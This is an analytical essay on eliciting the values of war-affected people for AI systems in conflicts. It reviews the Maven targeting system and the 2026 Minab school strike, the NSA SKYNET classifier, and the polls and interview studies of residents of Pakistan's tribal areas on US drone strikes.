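# Eliciting the values of affected populations when AI systems act in conflict zones

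## What does it mean to ask war-affected people for their values, and which AI systems would it concern?

Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value, from a single poll question to a long conversation. Pollsters, anthropologists and aid agencies each have their own methods, and AI developers have recently begun using it to help decide how their systems should behave. In war, AI systems now help armies choose targets and help aid agencies plan relief. Eliciting values is difficult there because the people affected did not choose these systems and disagree with one another about what should happen.

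Researchers can also barely reach these people. Soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, UN investigators reported that an internet shutdown had cut Iranians off from the outside world and from news of attacks in their own country (Center for Human Rights in Iran, *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran's Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen*, 2026). Foreign reporters needed the government's approval to work in Iran, and AFP said it could not get to Minab, the southern town where missiles had hit a school (*What we know about alleged strike on Iran school*, 2026). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the pictures from Minab showed that the people who suffer most in war are "civilians with no power in the decisions that led to conflict" (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026).

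The longest record of outsiders trying to ask war-affected people what they think comes from an earlier campaign, the CIA's armed drone flights over Pakistan's Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA) from 2004 to 2018. Pollsters, interviewers and ethnographers have argued ever since about what residents thought of the campaign.

### What an answer can mean

An affected population is everyone whose life, safety or livelihood changes because of an action in a conflict, including people it has displaced. Read literally, this definition includes militants, their neighbours, and anyone across a border whom the militants would have attacked. It excludes most of a country's public. Tariq Parvez, who helped to found Pakistan's counterterrorism authority, said in an interview for Shah's *Drone Blowback* (2018) that "drones are a distant threat for people in Punjab or Sindh", the country's two most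 populous provinces. A resident of Lahore, in Punjab, may have strong opinions about drone strikes without being part of the affected population.

War-affected people may express values, preferences or factual beliefs. A value, such as sparing children or being governed by one's own people, is a standard for judging options. A preference is a ranking of the options a person is offered, and it can change when the options or the facts change. A factual belief, such as that most of the dead were civilians, is a view of how things are that an investigation could in principle confirm or refute.

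Interviewers seldom get these separately. If a shopkeeper, a teacher and a farmer in one village each said "I oppose the strikes," a poll would record three identical answers, even if their reasons differed. The shopkeeper might believe that the missiles mostly kill civilians. The teacher might object to a foreign power killing anyone in Pakistan, and the farmer might hold that nobody may kill a man without a trial.

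If the missiles stopped hitting bystanders, and the shopkeeper came to believe this and had no other complaint, the shopkeeper would accept the strikes and the village would be two to one against. If the Pakistani air force then took over the same accurate drones, the teacher would accept the strikes too, making it two to one in favour. The farmer would still object until there were courts. All three opposed the original strikes, but they would judge the alternatives differently, and a commander who knew only the original count would not know which change mattered to whom.

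Approval is just as ambiguous. A resident who says yes to drones may like nothing about them and only prefer them to the army's artillery or Taliban rule. Shah found that many people in North Waziristan, the district drones hit most, were estranged from both the Pakistani state and the militants, which a yes-or-no question about American drones cannot record.

Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's answers into one decision or one guide for a system. Counting heads in the village was an example. The most familiar rule is a majority vote, but the farmer would probably reject it here, since a principle against killing without trial means little if two neighbours can overrule it.

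### What a system could follow

Even if war-affected people told us their values, it would be unclear what an AI system should do with their answers, because "aligning" a system with people can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six meanings, and arrives at each later one by criticizing the one before it.

A system could follow instructions, but following them literally can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. It could follow the intention behind an instruction, but people can intend harm, or intend something foolish because they lack information. It could also infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Gabriel's objections to this are especially strong in war: behaviour shows little about rare emergencies, some preferences are malicious, and people who have lived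 with deprivation may have learned to want less than they are due. Also, a family that stays in an area under drones may simply have no money to leave, and paying the Taliban's tax does not show that a man wants Taliban government.

The remaining candidates do not rely on observed choice. A system could act on informed preferences, those a person would have if they were rational and knew the facts. This would address the shopkeeper's case, where opposition depends on a belief about casualties, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt others. A system could also serve people's objective interests, such as health, shelter and security. Gabriel replies that a collective interest does not justify everything, and that it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person even to prevent violence. Or a system could follow values, and do what it morally ought to do "as defined by the individual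 or society." Gabriel favours this option, largely because principles can combine the others and can include rights, which are claims an individual holds against the group and are hard to add up. The farmer's rule is such a claim. Gabriel also warns that it may be hard to guarantee that a system trained to maximise a score will respect rights.

In this part of the discussion, Gabriel mostly considers one person and one agent. In war, the person who gives the instructions rarely lives with the result, so a targeting tool could fully satisfy its operator and still act against everything the people in the targeted area value. Gabriel also considers groups, and denies that data about what people believe can settle what a system ought to do, since people can be mistaken. On this view, the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles when people reasonably disagree. If Gabriel is right,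 value elicitation can inform that choice but cannot replace it.

### Three kinds of system, and who sets their values now

The most prominent AI system for **targeting support** in 2026 was the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can then list targets by type, rank them, and propose which unit should strike and with what munition. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list, all within minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days.

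The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab was among the places hit on the first morning. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died there, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Reporters broadly agree that US records still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard base years after it had become a school, but they disagree about the role software played.

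In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further, arguing that the compound had probably been on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that software comparing old and new satellite images might have spotted the school's added walls and separate entrance. Later reports gave the software a larger role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the site as a target, that some staff had trusted the recommendations too much, and that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings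 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials had passed over alerts in the targeting platform that old intelligence needed a fresh check, and had done so for "expediency".

Bloomberg's sources had seen the review from inside, so their account probably deserves more weight than the assurances given in March, but it does not make the earlier reports false. People let the record go out of date, and software then quickly passed it to other people who believed it. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes much the same combination. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

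The military customer sets most of the values such a system follows. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that these tools serve mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, said, "Militaries rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools". Skipping a check for the sake of speed means ranking one value above another, and the people of Minab had no part in that ranking. Suppliers have some influence, though a customer can go elsewhere. Klare writes that Anthropic's language model Claude had been used alongside Maven since late 2024, until the government barred the company for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to OpenAI and others. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration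 has also acknowledged in court that it used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes.

Aid agencies use machine learning to forecast where people will flee and to decide who should get help first. The UN refugee agency's Project Jetson, an experiment that began in 2017, tried to predict displacement within Somalia, and the Danish Refugee Council has built a model that forecasts displacement by country. These tools aren't used to launch attacks, but they still involve value judgments. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to send food to a district where nobody arrives or to miss a district where thousands do, and whether to help people leave or stay. Agency staff and their donors currently make these decisions, and the affected families might well choose differently.

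Aid workers can use **general language models** to translate or summarise, journalists can use them to check a picture, and residents can ask them what has just exploded. Their errors change what outsiders believe about a war. The AI Incident Database lists a report from March 2026 that Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok had misidentified a genuine photograph of the graves at Minab as an image of an unrelated disaster. Developers set the models' defaults through training and through published documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and a business that builds on a model can adjust some of them.

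### FATA and the drone campaign

FATA was a strip of land along the Afghan border, with seven districts called agencies. Tahir explains in *Bombing Pakistan* that the Frontier Crimes Regulations, which British officials drafted in 1901, applied there instead of the Pakistani constitution. A political agent ran each agency on behalf of the president with almost no oversight. Residents could vote for members of parliament, but parliament's laws did not apply in the area. The regulations also let the state punish a whole family or clan for one member's offence. Tahir therefore objects to calling the region "lawless", because it had a great deal of law, and that law permitted collective force against residents. In 2018 Pakistan merged FATA into the neighbouring province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa.

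After 2001 the Taliban, al-Qaeda and allied groups such as the Haqqani network based themselves there. Shah describes how the Taliban taxed residents and punished them harshly for small offences, especially after the army made a peace deal with the militants in September 2006. The army blockaded whole communities it suspected of sheltering foreign fighters. Its offensives drove out hundreds of thousands of people, and Shah writes that nearly every family in North Waziristan had lost a relative, lost property or fled.

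Drone strikes added to this. Shah puts the total at about 430 since 2004, roughly three quarters of the CIA's known strikes worldwide. They were concentrated in North and South Waziristan, and when Tahir wrote, only one of the 413 strikes until then had landed outside the tribal areas.

This history affects anything a resident might tell a stranger. Where the state punishes clans, a careless answer can get a person's cousins punished as well as the person. In Tahir's example from 2012, a Taliban commander banned polio vaccination in North Waziristan, and the political agent retaliated by suspending residents' passports and identity cards. Residents had at least three armed parties to fear, and each wanted to hear something different.

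### SKYNET, and the limit of the comparison

People flew the drones over FATA and decided when to fire. The nearest link to AI is SKYNET, a programme in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) applied machine learning to Pakistani phone records. Much of what the public knows about it comes from a June 2012 NSA slide presentation, which The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces.

The analysts wanted to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. They began with seven known couriers' phones and described each by 80 features of travel and phone use. They trained a classifier to tell these phones from 100,000 others picked at random, whose users they assumed were innocent, and tested it by leaving each known courier out of the training data in turn. When the threshold was set to miss half the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. Adding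 training data from phone numbers in intelligence reports about couriers cut that to 0.008 per cent.

The analysts ran their classifiers on about 55 million phones, so a rate of 0.18 per cent amounts to 99,000 phones, and even 0.008 per cent amounts to 4,400. Unless Pakistan contained thousands of al-Qaeda couriers, most of the flagged phones belonged to someone else. The top-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, whom the analysts identified on a slide as working for Al Jazeera. A reporter who goes to meet militants moves around somewhat like a courier. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, judged the error rates "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the training.

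The claim in that title goes well beyond the slides, which describe the results as preliminary and do not mention strikes. A second presentation in The Intercept's *SKYNET* material also puts a stage of "Analytic Triage" after the automated analysis. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, thought the original headline sensationalist and welcomed a reply in the Guardian that found the approach fairly normal for sifting data. However, Dawn cites the journalists Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald, who claimed that phone metadata was a primary means of finding drone targets. That may be so, but their claim concerns phone data in general. The NSA built the classifier and ran it over a large part of a country's phones, but it is not publicly known whether any of its scores ever led to a strike.

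The residents of FATA were answering questions about aircraft and the governments behind them, not about software. Some of their answers apply to AI targeting better than others. The teacher's objection to a foreign power and the farmer's demand for a trial apply whether an officer or a program picks the name. The shopkeeper's belief about who dies does not carry over, because a new system has its own kinds and rate of error, which someone would have to measure. There is a little such evidence for Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no sign that the AI had reduced harm to civilians.

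FATA is still a useful case because unusually many researchers asked people living under remote strikes there, or their displaced relatives, what they thought of the strikes. Their findings ranged from broad support to near-total rejection. Since they were all studying the same campaign in the same small territory, much of the disagreement probably comes from whom they reached and exactly what they asked.

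## What did opinion polls find in Pakistan's drone-struck areas?

Between about 2008 and 2017, researchers asked people from FATA about drones in at least five surveys. In four of them, most respondents opposed the American strikes. In the earliest, a slim majority called the strikes accurate, but the questions differed, so this result does not contradict the others.

### The surveys

The Aryana Institute for Regional Research and Advocacy (AIRRA), a think tank of researchers and political activists from FATA and the neighbouring province, ran the earliest survey. Farhat Taj, a member of the institute and a research fellow at the University of Oslo, described it in *A survey of Drone Attacks in Pakistan* (2010). Five teams of five researchers visited Wana and Ladda in South Waziristan, Miranshah and Razmak in North Waziristan, and Parachinar in Kurram between November and January, most likely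 in 2008–09. They handed out 650 questionnaires in Pashto, Urdu and English to people who worked in business, education, health and transport, and 550 answered. Of the respondents, 52 per cent thought the drones were accurate, 60 per cent thought they damaged the militant organisations, and 45 per cent said the attacks brought fear and terror to ordinary people.

AIRRA never asked whether the American strikes should continue. A person can think the strikes are accurate and still object to them, as the farmer who wanted trials would. The sample was also probably more educated than the population, since the teams gave written questionnaires to people in particular lines of work. In the 2010 poll, more than a quarter of respondents had never been to school. The institute's researchers nevertheless concluded that most people in the region wanted to be part of the Pakistani state, though they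 had not asked about this.

The campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *British citizen killed by drone strike as Pakistan opposition to drones increases* (2010), cites a BBC report that the institute had found a much higher share of residents, about 80 per cent, calling the strikes accurate. The 52 per cent figure is safer because Taj gives the wording of the question and the number of respondents.

The 2010 tribal areas poll is the best documented of the five. The New America Foundation, a Washington policy institute, and Terror Free Tomorrow, a non-profit that runs polls about extremism, published it as *Public Opinion in Pakistan's Tribal Regions* (2010). The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress funds, paid for it. The Community Appraisal and Motivation Programme (CAMP), a Pakistani organisation, interviewed 1,000 adults face to face between 30 June and 20 July 2010. When asked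 about "United States military drone strikes" inside FATA, 21.5 per cent of respondents supported them and 75.4 per cent opposed them, including 70.8 per cent who strongly opposed them.

CAMP had also been running its own polls in FATA since 2007. For the 2011 round, which Shinwari (2012) reports in *Understanding FATA*, it surveyed 4,000 people, half of them women, and held 18 focus groups. Asked whether drone strikes were justified, almost two thirds answered "never" and 1.7 per cent "always", according to the blog post *More survey gold from Understanding FATA* (2012). The British government seems to have helped pay for this work. The Express Tribune's *Drone strikes* (2013) reports that a minister told parliament the Foreign Office had "supported" surveys in which the share answering "never justified" rose from 59 per cent in 2010 to 63 per cent in 2011. These figures match CAMP's exactly,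 though the newspaper does not name CAMP.

The last of the five is much smaller. Yousaf (2017), in *CIA Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, collected 132 responses, 87 of them online, and found some respondents through the contacts of earlier ones (snowball sampling). Half of all respondents came from Khyber Agency, which is close to Peshawar and saw few strikes. Thirteen were women, and 76 were under 30. About 26 per cent supported the strikes and 69 per cent opposed them. Yousaf says the sample does not represent FATA.

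Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about drones in national polls of Pakistan in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2014. Butt (2019) discusses the results in *Article Review 108*, a review of Shah's work. In 2010, only a minority of Pakistanis gave an opinion. In 2012, 55 per cent had heard at least a little about the strikes, and almost all of those people thought the strikes were a bad thing. In 2013 and 2014, about two thirds of all respondents disapproved of them.

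| Survey | Respondents | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither, or no answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRRA, probably 2008–09 | 550 people in five places in the Waziristans and Kurram | Are the strikes accurate? | 52% | 48% | None reported | Taj |
| 2010 tribal areas poll | 1,000 people in all seven agencies | Do you support or oppose US strikes? | 21.5% | 75.4% | 3.1% | New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow |
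| CAMP 2010 | FATA residents | Are the strikes justified? | 29% | 59% | 12% | Butt |
| CAMP 2011 | 4,000 FATA residents | Are the strikes justified? | 6% | 63% | 31% | Butt |
| Yousaf 2017 | 132 people from FATA | Do you support US strikes? | 26% | 69% | 5% | Yousaf |
| Pew 2010 | Pakistanis nationally | View of the strikes | Minority gave a view | Minority gave a view | Majority | Butt |
| Pew 2012 | The 55% of Pakistanis who had heard of the strikes | Are they a good or bad thing? | Not given | 97% | Not given | Butt |
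| Pew 2013 | Pakistanis nationally | Do you approve or disapprove? | 5% | 68% | 27% | Butt |
| Pew 2014 | Pakistanis nationally | Do you approve or disapprove? | 3% | 66% | 30% | Butt |

Pew's figures are good evidence of opinion in Pakistan as a whole, but not in FATA. Shah, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2016), calls them deeply misleading because the army and the militants had closed off the conflict zone, so Pew drew its samples mostly from towns that the strikes did not touch. Butt answers that Pew weights its results, a standard technique. Weighting can correct for interviewing too few villagers, but not for leaving out districts that no interviewer entered. Pew's respondents were also much more likely to give no opinion (30 per cent in 2014) than FATA residents were in 2010 (3.1 per cent).

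The last four FATA surveys are broadly consistent, as Butt finds, but they are not all independent. CAMP did the interviewing for three of them, so a flaw in how it worked could have affected all three. The fourth, Yousaf's, represents only its respondents.

Support fell from 29 per cent to 6 per cent in the year between CAMP's two surveys, but the share saying "never justified" rose by only 4 points. The remainder grew from 12 per cent to 31 per cent. Those people may have chosen an answer such as "rarely", or they may have declined to answer; the totals in Butt's table do not separate the two. So it would be rash to conclude that a fifth of FATA turned against drones in 2011.

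### How the 2010 pollsters found their respondents

The pollsters used the 1998 census to choose 120 villages, with each agency's number in proportion to its population. Interviewers divided every village into four quarters and took a starting point in each, two for men and two for women. From there they took a random walk, following a fixed rule about which way to turn and skipping three households after each completed interview. This method suits places with no list of addresses, and it keeps interviewers from choosing the people who look friendliest, provided they stick to the route.

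All 22 interviewers and six supervisors lived in FATA. They approached 1,294 people, of whom 294 refused, for a published response rate of 77.3 per cent. Supervisors sat in on 54.1 per cent of the interviews and went back in person to check another 27.8 per cent. This was a careful design for a war zone, and the pollsters described their methods more fully than anyone else who surveyed the area.

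The description implies twelve interviews per village, three around each of four starting points, but 1,000 interviews across 120 villages comes to about eight per village. Interviewing only men in some places would explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it. The pollsters also corrected the report in October 2010, because the first version had wrongly suggested that the results included 200 separate interviews with tribal elders.

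A much bigger problem is that conditions allowed CAMP to interview only men in North and South Waziristan, the two agencies where the strikes were concentrated. Excluding women there created a coverage error that more interviews elsewhere could not have reduced. The 365 women who took part all lived in the other five agencies. The published margin of error, 3 points either way, covers only chance variation in who was selected from the people interviewers could reach.

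The pollsters did not publish the answers by agency or by sex either. Their 75.4 per cent is an average over a territory where some valleys had drones overhead for years and others saw almost none. The figure for Waziristan matters more than this average for a question about affected populations, but the report does not include it.

### Whose drones, and compared with what?

The same 1,000 people answered several questions about using force against militants, and their support varied widely depending on who would use it. Some 68.8 per cent favoured the Pakistani military pursuing the Taliban, al-Qaeda and foreign fighters inside FATA. Support fell to 27.5 per cent if the American military worked alongside the Pakistani military, and to 6.9 per cent if the Americans acted alone.

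The same respondents answered both questions, so subtraction gives a minimum of 61.9 per cent who supported pursuit of the militants by Pakistan but not by the United States alone. The militants were the same in both cases, so these respondents cannot have been defending them. Like the teacher in the earlier example, they seem to have cared who did the killing.

While 21.5 per cent supported American drone strikes, 38.0 per cent thought the Pakistani military should launch its own and 34.3 per cent thought it never should. So at least 16.5 per cent wanted Pakistani drone strikes without supporting American ones. This comparison is rougher than the one about ground forces, because interviewers asked whether people supported American strikes that were already happening, but whether Pakistan "should" or "should never" begin its own, and 13.1 per cent took neither side on the second question.

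Support for Pakistani drones was 30.8 points lower than support for Pakistani soldiers pursuing the same enemies. Many people in FATA therefore seem to have objected to drones themselves as well as to the country operating them. The headline figure on American strikes does not separate these two objections.

In the 2010 poll, 47.8 per cent of respondents thought the strikes mostly killed civilians, 16.2 per cent thought they mostly killed militants, and 33.1 per cent said both. Since 75.4 per cent opposed the strikes, at least 27.6 per cent opposed them without believing that most of the dead were civilians. Better information about casualties might not have changed their minds. When Yousaf asked opponents for their reasons, 49 cited civilian casualties and 27 cited illegality and Pakistan's sovereignty. Supporters mostly said that the strikes worked, or that they did less damage than the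 Pakistani army's operations. The proportions mean little in a sample like Yousaf's, but opponents clearly had more than one kind of objection.

These answers also help explain the apparent contradiction between AIRRA and the later polls. AIRRA asked whether the drones were accurate and offered only yes or no as answers. Many of the 2010 respondents who said "both" might have said yes if given that choice. Together with those who said "militants", they make up 49.3 per cent, close to the 52 per cent who said yes in AIRRA's survey. This does not show that the two samples agreed, since nobody knows how the "both" group would have split. But the two surveys got nearly the same result on their most similarly worded question. 70 per cent of AIRRA's respondents wanted the Pakistani military to carry out targeted strikes on militants, and 68.8 per cent in 2010 wanted it to pursue them.

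CAMP's own survey asked whether strikes were justified, which is different again from asking whether people opposed them. Someone who would accept a strike on Osama bin Laden but on no one else would oppose the campaign, yet could not truthfully say that strikes were never justified. This may be why only 59 per cent chose "never" in that survey in 2010, while 75.4 per cent opposed the strikes in the other poll CAMP carried out that year.

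Answers also depend on whether people are asked about drones separately or alongside other options. When Yousaf asked respondents which counterterrorism methods they would support, more than half the answers went to jirgas, the councils of elders that settle tribal disputes, and under a tenth to American drone strikes. Yet 26 per cent had said they supported the strikes when asked about them alone. In 2010, when interviewers read out a list of problems and asked about each in turn, 75.2 per cent called drone attacks an important problem. When Yousaf asked for the major issue facing FATA, one person in 132 named drones. By then the strikes had become rare, so some of that change is real. But people who consider drones an important problem may not name them when they can choose only one, especially where 94.7 per cent of people are worried about jobs.

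The 2010 questionnaire attributed the strikes to the "United States military", though the CIA directed them. This wording may have reduced support for the strikes, since 79.3 per cent of respondents had a very unfavourable view of that military. Interviewers also asked whether "supporting more drone attacks" was an important goal for Pakistan's government, and 27.7 per cent said it was. This question did not name a country carrying out the attacks. The result is only about six points above the support for American strikes, and the two questions also differ in other ways.

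### What the silences suggest

Non-response can mean refusing a whole survey, as 294 people did in 2010, or refusing or failing to answer one question. Refusals and "don't know" answers together came to 3.1 per cent on American drones, 12.1 per cent on the presence of the Pakistani Taliban in FATA, and 34.7 per cent on Siraj Haqqani, a leader of the militant network that held much of North Waziristan.

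Fear of reprisal does not fully explain why respondents withheld opinions on some subjects more often than others. A Haqqani fighter might hear what a villager had told an interviewer, whereas the crew of an aircraft would not care. But 19.8 per cent also gave no opinion of the FATA Development Authority, a government body responsible for public works, and 13.6 per cent gave none of Manmohan Singh, then India's prime minister, though neither was likely to harm anyone for an answer. People often say "don't know" because they do not know, and such answers made up 30.6 points of the 34.7 per cent who gave no opinion of Haqqani.

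Outright refusals are a better sign of fear, though the numbers are small. Only 0.7 per cent of respondents refused to answer the question about American drones and 1.0 per cent the one about the Development Authority, compared with 3.8 per cent for the presence of the Pakistani Taliban and 6.5 per cent for Mullah Omar, leader of the Afghan Taliban. So some respondents probably were afraid to talk about armed men. The refusal rate was also 6.1 per cent on whether Pakistan should launch its own drones, perhaps because answering meant judging their own army.

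Counts of refusals leave out people who were frightened but answered anyway. Fear, politeness or hope of gain can lead people to misreport, that is, to give an opinion they do not hold, and a table of results does not show which answers are sincere. In the 2010 poll, nobody refused to give an opinion of the Pakistani army, and 82.8 per cent were favourable. The army may have been that popular, but after its blockades and offensives, it was also prudent to praise it to a stranger.

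The same difficulty applies to questions about the drones. If militants punished people for approving of the strikes, frightened supporters could safely answer "oppose" instead of refusing to answer. The non-response rate of 3.1 per cent is therefore consistent with nearly everybody holding a firm opinion, but also with many people hiding theirs. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts and how to end them, considers residents' real feelings impossible to gauge because those who fear the militants or the military speak carefully. That is probably too pessimistic about questions where the dangerous answer was also the common one, as Taj's objections illustrate.

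### Taj's objections

Shortly after the poll appeared, Taj attacked it in a newspaper column, *An unethical survey on FATA*. She had a stake in the argument because she belonged to the institute whose survey had suggested the opposite. She wrote that most people in FATA welcomed the strikes, and that those in the worst-hit parts of Waziristan became upset when the strikes paused. She objected mainly that much of the population had left and could not be sampled, that those who remained were too afraid to answer honestly, and that CAMP could not be trusted.

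Her point about displacement is a good one. She writes that by the summer of 2010 army operations had emptied upper Orakzai and the whole Mehsud area of South Waziristan, and had displaced people from large parts of the other agencies. The pollsters chose their villages from a census taken twelve years earlier, and their account of the method does not mention displacement or what interviewers did when a village was deserted. They asked respondents for their tribe and published the answers, which name 41 tribes. The survey's publishers called it comprehensive, but its respondents included 197 Wazirs, 71 Dawars and no Mehsuds, who are one of the main tribes of South Waziristan.

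It is harder to say how the absence of the displaced Mehsuds affected the result. They had lived under drones and under the Pakistani Taliban, whose leaders came from among them, and then lost their homes to an army offensive. Taj says that the displaced people she spoke to blamed the army for most of the damage and were comfortable with drone strikes on militants. Others could have come to hate everyone who had bombed the area. Shah raises the same objection to the poll, which Butt finds strange because Shah himself interviewed displaced people whom he had not selected at random. Butt is right about the inconsistency, but the poll's sample is still missing these people.

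Taj makes a reasonable case about fear but overstates it. She writes that there was "no question of locals giving honest answers", because honesty would mean instant beheading. Yet 68.5 per cent of respondents told an interviewer that they opposed the presence of the Pakistani Taliban, and 69.6 per cent called defeating Taliban fighters an important goal. So many people are unlikely to have said this if they were generally terrified of the militants.

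This does not rule out a narrower version of her argument. Expressing dislike of the Taliban may have been fairly safe, while approving of American drones could mark a person as a spy. Butt himself quotes the journalist Steve Coll, who says the strikes set off a hunt for informers around Miranshah and Mir Ali in which the Taliban killed hundreds of local leaders and their relatives. Yousaf cites another journalist, Taha Siddiqui, who believes that fear of the Taliban made people speak against drones to reporters and survey teams. If so, true support in those places was higher than the polls recorded. Without the figures by agency, nobody can check whether people there answered differently from people in safer areas. Supervisors sat in on half the interviews to guard against lazy interviewers, but this does not address respondents' fear, since it put another stranger in the room.

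Taj might add that AIRRA's respondents faced the same danger and still spoke fairly well of the drones, and that their answers are more believable because giving them was risky. This argument has some merit, but AIRRA's teams belonged to an organisation of activists opposed to the Taliban, and respondents who wanted to please them or shared their politics would have leaned towards approving of the drones. The opinions of the 100 people who declined to take part in AIRRA's survey are also unknown, as are those of the 294 who declined CAMP's.

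Her allegation against CAMP is so far unsupported. She says she has heard researchers, journalists and activists accuse the organisation of fabricating data, but she names none of them and gives no example. The return visits and supervised interviews would make it harder for an individual interviewer to invent answers, but they could not protect against dishonesty by CAMP as a whole, because the supervisors also worked for CAMP. The published method therefore gives no reason to believe the allegation, but ruling it out would take an independent check of the original interviews or a survey by someone else. The result was unwelcome to the American government, which had funded the poll, and this offers some reassurance.

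### North Waziristan in 2011

CAMP's 2011 survey might have filled the gap left by the 2010 polls, because it has results by agency. According to Shah, support for drone strikes was highest in North Waziristan. That would be important if it held up, because it would mean the people with the most experience of the strikes opposed them least.

Sources disagree about how many people in North Waziristan supported drone strikes. Critics cite 16.3 per cent in support, with 58 per cent saying the strikes were never justified, while Shah puts support at 21 per cent. Butt and Yousaf give only the totals for FATA as a whole, which do not show which figure is right. The gap might come from grouping the answers differently, for instance if only one side counted people who thought strikes were "rarely" justified as supporters, but this is a guess. It is still unclear which figure matches the agency table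 in Shinwari's report.

Both figures for support in North Waziristan are roughly three times the 6 per cent in FATA as a whole, so Shah's claim that the area was unusually favourable is plausible whichever is correct. Both also leave supporters as a small minority there. If the critics are right that 58 per cent ruled the strikes out altogether, these opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one even on Shah's figure. Butt allows that North Waziristan "may be quite pro-drone", but CAMP's survey does not show this. Shah's case for a favourable majority in the area rests on his interviews.

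## Why did interview studies of the same people reach opposite conclusions?

Human rights researchers who interviewed people from North Waziristan in 2012 and 2013 described communities living in fear of drones. Two academics who interviewed people from the tribal areas for later studies reported that most of them supported the strikes. The two groups interviewed different kinds of people and asked different questions, so many of their findings are compatible. But they contradict each other about how many residents approved of the strikes and how often the missiles killed civilians.

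### Interviews about harm

The best-known interviews appear in *Living Under Drones* (2012), by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law. In December 2011 Reprieve, a London legal charity that campaigns against drone strikes, asked a Stanford human rights clinic to investigate them, and an NYU clinic joined later. The researchers made two trips to Pakistan in the first half of 2012 and conducted more than 130 interviews. Of these, 69 were with people from North Waziristan who had survived or witnessed strikes, lived under surveillance or lost relatives. The rest were with officials, doctors, aid workers, journalists and other experts.

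The army kept foreigners out of FATA, so residents had to travel to Islamabad, Peshawar and other cities for the interviews. The trips took between eight hours and several days and passed through dozens of checkpoints. Reprieve's Pakistani partner, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, gives legal help to drone victims and helped find most of the 69 interviewees. Nine were its clients. The two charities paid for most of the travel, and one of their staff joined the clinics' researchers and a translator for some interviews. Nearly all the interviewees were men, so the researchers learned about women's lives mainly from husbands, sons and fathers.

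The interviewees described the strikes, the bodies and how their daily lives had changed. Some said they stayed away from funerals and tribal councils, kept their children home from school, or hesitated to help the wounded in case a second missile followed the first. Jennifer Gibson, one of the student researchers and later a lawyer at Reprieve, wrote in Common Dreams (2012) that people had also become reluctant to invite neighbours home, because any visitor might be an informer marking the house for an attack.

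Amnesty International's *Will I Be Next?* (2013) draws on just over 60 interviews with survivors, relatives, other residents, officials and members of armed groups. Amnesty examined nine of the 45 strikes reported in North Waziristan between January 2012 and August 2013. Its local investigators got into parts of the district. They worked in separate teams, then compared the accounts they heard and checked them against photographs, video and satellite images. The main cases were a strike in October 2012 that killed Mamana Bibi, a 68-year-old woman gathering vegetables, and a series of strikes in July 2012 that killed 18 labourers, some of whom had come to help the injured.

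After one witness spoke to Amnesty International, men in plain clothes warned the witness not to give out any more information about drone victims. The witness could not tell whether the men were Taliban. This threat would have led residents to conceal the harm drones did, whereas critics of such reports often suppose that fear of the militants led residents to exaggerate it.

### Interviews about approval

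In *Drone Blowback in Pakistan is a Myth. Here's Why*, Shah (2016) tests the theory of "blowback", which holds that drone strikes create new militants by making people want revenge. Shah interviewed 147 adults from North Waziristan in 2015. An army offensive in June 2014 had driven them and some 800,000 others out of the district, to places where a researcher could reach them. The interviewees included tribal elders, reporters, lawyers, teachers, students and local members of seven political parties. Of the 147, 79 per cent endorsed the strikes, 64 per cent thought they hit militants accurately, and 56 per cent believed they seldom killed anyone else. A student from the town of Mir Ali called drones "the closest thing to getting your prayers answered" when the state had abandoned people to the Taliban.

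In *Precise and Popular*, Ansari (2022) interviewed 116 people from all seven agencies and the small frontier regions beside them. Two thirds favoured the strikes, the opposite of what Ansari had expected. All the supporters acknowledged that drones had killed civilians. They had opposed the early strikes, which they said missed targets and frightened people, but changed their minds between about 2009 and 2011 as the strikes became more accurate.

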